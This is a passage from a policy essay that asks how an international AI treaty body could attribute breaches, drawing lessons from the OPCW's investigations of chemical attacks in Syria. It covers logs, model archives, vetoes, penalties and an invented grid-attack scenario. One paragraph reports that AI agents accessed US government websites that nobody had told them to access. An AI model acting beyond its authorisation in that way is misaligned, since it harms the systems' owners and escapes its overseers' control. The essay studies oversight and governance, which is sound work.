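*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes an AI oversight body "analogous to the OPCW", which would keep a registry of computing hardware, set production quotas for chips and require declarations of data centres. It describes two ways of enforcing the Convention, which are recommending measures to the members and referring a case to the UN Security Council. In Syria's case, the members agreed on a suspension that did the country little harm, and vetoes blocked action in the Security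 Council.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and proposes escalating penalties. A state would first face compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, then lose its certification, and finally be referred to a multilateral enforcement body. Participating states could respond with export controls and cut off its access to shared computing power. The referral step copies the IAEA's power to report a state to the Security Council, so it could face the same vetoes.

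### What evidence a breach would leave

A forbidden training run leaves physical traces because it needs many chips, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. If inspectors find an undeclared data centre, they at least know whose territory it is on, as they would with a nerve-agent plant. Under MIRI's draft, they also don't need to prove what the owner intended, because unauthorised development above its limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. The Convention has no such presumption for chlorine, which is legal unless someone intends to use it as a weapon.

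But location does not always determine who is responsible. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Their draft would hold each of the three states responsible for the activity on its own territory.

Misuse of an existing model is harder to attribute. If someone uses AI to break into a power company, the victim can see the damage but usually can't tell which model was used or who gave the instructions. The AI company that runs the model has the best record, since its logs can contain the prompts, answers, payment details and network addresses. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, no AI company has such logs.

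| | Chemical attack in Syria | Misuse of a model run by a company | Misuse of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that outsiders can find | Residue, munition remnants, patients | Damaged systems, fake accounts, published text | The same as for a company's model |
| Best evidence of who did it | Munition design, chemistry, flight observations | The company's logs | The attacker's computers, or the records of whoever rented out the chips |
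| How investigators may lose it | Someone fills the crater or moves the remnants | The company deletes the logs or keeps them secret | The attacker wipes the disks |

Open weights are already too widespread for a treaty to recall. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed limit by mid-2025. They accepted that nobody could stop people from using the many models whose weights were public.

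Investigators can learn more from logs than from a bomb fragment, but logs are easier to fake. Staging the attack on Khan Shaykhun would have required sarin with the right impurities and a convincing crater. Someone who wanted to frame Russia for misusing a chatbot could start by writing prompts in Russian. Keeping up the deception for months, with consistent payments, working hours and contacts, would be much harder, so investigators should trust a long record more than a single incident.

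An AI system may also do something that nobody ordered. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier. The company had not noticed at the time. The IIT had to ask whether a rogue unit might have dropped a chlorine cylinder, but it could assume that a person had decided to drop it. An AI treaty would need a rule on when a state is responsible for actions by agents that neither the state nor its companies ordered.

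### Companies do this work now

AI companies already attribute misuse of their models. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators appeared to control a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees seemed not to know who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

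OpenAI was cautious in attributing the campaigns. The Russian operators wrote mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia, although they used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The company suggested a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the campaign to it. It named no person or organisation behind the Iranian campaign. OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* found that shared content was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between two Chinese operations. The JIM was similarly cautious, leaving five of its 11 cases undetermined.

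Some of the best evidence came from the operators themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI usually did not see them use it to create campaign material. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, adds that these reports gave information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which revealed how it tried to avoid detection.

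The JIM and the IIT never published evidence this close to the people giving the orders. But operators have good reason to exaggerate their success when they report to a boss, so their reports are better evidence of who they worked for than of what a campaign achieved.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can look for the fake centre's publications, but OpenAI did not identify the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, and the public cannot inspect the accounts. OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, and it also held the logs, investigated the users and decided to ban them. The IIT also withheld witness statements from its report on Douma, but it included measurements that an engineer could test. An AI treaty body could examine the logs in confidence and publish about as much detail as the IIT did.

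An AI treaty body could also combine logs from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, so no single company sees the whole operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian-origin campaign that the company had exposed in October 2024. A year later the campaign was still active, and its operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools. Exposure and a ban may have made the campaign slower or more expensive, but they did not stop it.

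The OPCW published a report in March 2026 on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, the OPCW cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its safety tests for outside review. An AI treaty would therefore have to require its members to pass laws that force companies to preserve and share logs.

### Who could shut the investigators down

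Russia ended the JIM by vetoing its renewal, so an AI treaty body should have a standing mandate that continues unless its opponents win a new vote to end it. MIRI's draft treaty has unlimited duration. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to disable its large chip clusters or hand control of them to the Council. This requirement would strongly deter states from leaving if anyone could enforce it against the United States or China.

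The draft nevertheless allows vetoes over the technical body's budget and leadership, because the Council must adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General, who serves a four-year term, by consensus. The draft has no fallback if the two powers disagree, so either could leave the body without money or a leader. The JIM had no new head when sarin hit Khan Shaykhun because it had been renewed late. A treaty could avoid this by keeping the old budget and Director-General in place until members agreed on new ones.

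Choosing between majority voting and a veto is harder. Because the OPCW decides by majority, Russia could not close the IIT. But majority voting did not get the IIT into Syria while Assad was in power, and it would not help an AI treaty that the United States and China refused to join. The JIM's unanimous mandate gave it a legal right of access that Syria partly respected, but Russia, which had voted for the mandate, could end it by vetoing its renewal.

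A reasonable compromise would let a majority, or the Director-General, open an investigation and publish the facts, and require broader agreement only for penalties. This would preserve the part of the OPCW system that worked. The two powers might still object, since publication alone could embarrass them, but they would give up much less than control over sanctions.

Excluding the accused state from votes on its own case would also help, but it would not be enough. Syria had no seat on the Security Council in 2017, but Russia voted to protect it.

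### Access, samples and records

Resolution 2235 obliged Syria to give the JIM full access, but the JIM never obtained the flight records it asked for, and Syria faced no consequences. A treaty that grants a right of access should also set a consequence for refusing it. MIRI's draft does this for declared training runs by letting the technical body forbid a run if it cannot see enough of the data. A treaty could apply the same idea to investigations by treating refusal as a breach in itself, or by letting investigators assume that the missing records would have supported the accusation. That assumption should be open to challenge, because records can also disappear by accident.

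The investigators must also be free to report without visiting the site, which Russia's draft of November 2017 would have forbidden. Otherwise whoever controls the site can block a finding by refusing access.

Three years before the Khan Shaykhun attack, the OPCW took samples of Syria's DF, a sarin ingredient. Taking them was the most useful preparation for the later investigation, in which the JIM compared them with the sarin from the town. An AI treaty body could keep copies of declared models for similar comparisons. MIRI's draft would let its technical body request copies during and after any monitored training run. If investigators later found a suspicious model on a server, they could check whether someone had developed it from a declared one.

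A match would have the same limitation as the chemical evidence. It could show where a model came from, but not who used it, because someone might have stolen it. With an open-weight model, a match would show almost nothing, since anyone could have downloaded the model.

An archive of models would also be much more dangerous than a shelf of samples, because a thief could copy an entire model, whereas a few millilitres of stolen DF would be only a tiny part of Syria's stockpile. Russian intelligence officers tried to break into the OPCW's wifi in 2018, and an AI archive would attract at least as much interest.

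The treaty body could keep a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) of each log. Changing the file changes the code, so investigators could detect later tampering without holding anyone's private conversations. They could not tell from the hash whether the log was complete and accurate when the hash was made.

### From a finding to a penalty

The Syrian case supports separating the people who establish facts from the governments that judge them. Russia's draft of April 2018 left attribution to the Security Council, where Russia could have vetoed a finding of responsibility as well as any punishment. The OPCW's inspectors could publish a finding that a quarter of the members disliked, and the members then voted on what it meant.

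MIRI's draft is closer to the Russian model. Its technical body may compile documents and recommend remedies, but the Council determines whether there was a breach, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General may share information with the public to reduce the risk of human extinction, but the draft does not guarantee that a finding against a Council member would be published.

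An AI treaty body could have a single team establish both what happened and who did it, with separate reviewers to challenge its conclusions. The investigation should not pass from one team to another, because most of the delay in the Marea and Kafr Zeita cases came before the IIT started work on them.

In 2013 the Security Council promised to punish chemical attacks in Syria, but the promise failed because it depended on a second vote. Fixing penalties in advance would remove that vote. The ladder of penalties in *The Open-Weight Paradox* is a start. Losing access to advanced chips or shared computing would hurt many countries more than losing its vote at the OPCW hurt Syria, though it would do much less harm to a country that makes its own chips.

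If painful sanctions automatically follow a finding, governments may put more pressure on the investigators or refuse to let them start. The safest combination seems to be modest automatic steps, such as extra inspections and a freeze on chip deliveries, with heavier ones left to a vote. The OPCW took a small step in this direction in 2023, when it made reports on chemical shipments compulsory for any other member found to have used chemical weapons.

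### Deadlines and the pace of AI

The OPCW could suspend Syria's rights only after its Executive Council had set a deadline, which it did in 2020 by giving Syria 90 days. MIRI's draft treaty sets much shorter limits for the accused, but no limit on how long its Council can take to rule. These limits don't cover the longest delays in Syria, which came while cases waited for investigators.

AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every 3.6 months. They would then double ten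 times, growing by a factor of 1,024, during a three-year investigation, which is as long as the IIT's fastest. Models that could handle 27-hour tasks at the start could handle tasks of about 27,600 hours by the end, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

The starting point and the pace are assumptions, and real progress could be slower or faster. A treaty that stopped AI development would also stop the doubling, so the calculation matters most for a weaker agreement, or for a state that keeps developing AI in secret while investigators work on its previous breach.

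Better methods would also make the next breach easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later, less than four times the level at which monitoring begins in their draft.

The JIM took under seven months to reach its finding on Khan Shaykhun, but even that would be long enough for nearly two doublings at the assumed pace. An AI body would need to report within weeks. To guard against hasty mistakes, it could publish a provisional finding, state how strong the evidence was for each part, and update it later. The JIM did something like this when it resolved the Qmenas case two months after first leaving it open.

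### One invented breach, two investigations

Suppose states have signed a treaty banning AI attacks on civilian infrastructure, and on 1 March AI agents shut down the electricity grid of a country called Norland. The agents ran on rented chips in Tolan, where police seized one server within a week and found a model on it. Norland suspects the military intelligence service of Sarvia, whose closest ally has a veto on the treaty's council. The treaty body has a copy of a similar model, which Sarvia had declared two years earlier but never released.

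The countries and evidence are invented, but the timing in the table comes from Syria. The first body moves at the pace of the Khan Shaykhun case, and the second at the pace of Ltamenah, the IIT's first and fastest case.

| Stage | A body like the JIM | A body like the IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Expires on 17 November unless the council renews it | Permanent |
| Confirming the attack | A separate team reports in late May | A separate team reports, and the case then waits its turn |
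| Records of who rented the chips | Tolan must hand them over and does so in June | The rental company has deleted them by the time investigators ask |
| Sarvia's response | Sends two officers who answer in general terms | Refuses to recognise the body |
| Finding | 22 September | Three years after the attack |
| Penalty | The ally vetoes sanctions | A majority suspends Sarvia's voting rights after four years and one month |
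| The next attack | Nobody investigates, because the ally has also vetoed renewal | The same body investigates |

Both bodies can show that the model on the server came from Sarvia's. The first can also trace the server's rent through a front company to a Sarvian official, which makes theft by a third party unlikely. The second lacks the payment records and has to exclude theft with weaker evidence, such as similarities to earlier attacks. Its finding might still be correct, but Sarvia could more easily cast doubt on it.

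The comparison is slightly unfair to the IIT, which did not exist when the attacks on Ltamenah took place. A permanent body with enough staff could start investigating on the first day. If it also had the JIM's right of access and could order companies to preserve their records at once, it could reach the September finding and still exist for the next case. Punishment would still depend on governments, and even the certainty of being identified deters little when the expected penalty is small, as the deterrence model in the previous section illustrates.

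### Can attribution replace monitoring?

Some governments would prefer a treaty body that only investigated breaches, because routine monitoring is intrusive and expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets, and a body that examined their records only after a serious incident would see far fewer of those secrets.

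Monitoring also takes time to build. The same proposal notes that the IAEA approved its model inspection agreement 13 years after its founding, and it treats data centre inspections as a long-term goal. An investigative team needs experts, money and a legal mandate, so governments could probably set one up sooner. Monitoring large data centres would also do little to stop someone misusing an open-weight model on a few computers, and investigating afterwards may be the main tool available in such cases.

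The argument against relying on attribution is that it would come too late for some harms. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence because they think it could kill everyone. A reader who considers that unlikely can still accept the narrower point that a dangerous model is easy to copy, and that once its weights have spread, punishing the state that trained it would not remove the copies.

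*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to American companies. It says outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, and proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be written so that others can verify and independently audit them.

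Monitors can also see a lot of evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is a useful safeguard, and the treaty body should have it too. But readers still have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see, just as they have to trust the IIT about the passages it blacked out.

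Syria shows the risk of relying on declarations and inspections alone, since they failed to prevent the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. But they did supply the DF samples that helped to attribute it. Registers of chips, copies of models and preserved logs would likewise be far more useful to an AI body if someone collected them before a breach.

Attribution is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring in a treaty that limits the training of powerful models. A government that had to choose between them should choose monitoring, even though monitoring will miss some cheating. Attribution is more useful against misuse, especially of models that are already public.

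### How far one wartime case can guide an AI treaty

Assad was fighting a civil war for his survival, and gas sometimes helped him win a battle. A government that trained a forbidden AI model in peacetime would have other motives, such as commercial advantage or fear of falling behind a rival. It might care more about its reputation than Assad did, because it would have more trade and investment to lose, but it might care less about being named as a violator if it believed the model would give it a decisive lead.

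Because Russia protected Assad, Syria is an unusually hard test of attribution. A state without such an ally might give in after a finding that Assad could ignore, so Syria does not show that naming violators never works. Investigators also have no attack to study when the prospect of exposure deters a state. The comparison is less encouraging for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty, because they could protect themselves without the kind of ally Syria needed.

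The ban on chemical weapons also had much broader support than any limit on AI has today. Governments had condemned gas since 1925, and most had no chemical weapons to give up when they joined the Convention, whereas AI is valuable to almost every economy and army. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons with nuclear weapons, reports similar objections to an IAEA for AI: governments do not agree on the risks, AI moves faster than institutions, and private actors play a much larger part. The role of private actors is a problem for any body modelled on the OPCW, whose members are states.

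Syria is also the Convention's worst case. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts the Convention among the most effective arms control agreements even though some members have violated it, and argues that partly successful agreements can still reduce suffering. Nearly every country has joined, and members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. An AI treaty with the same record might be well worth having if no single violation could cause a catastrophe. MIRI believes one could, in which case that record would not be good enough.
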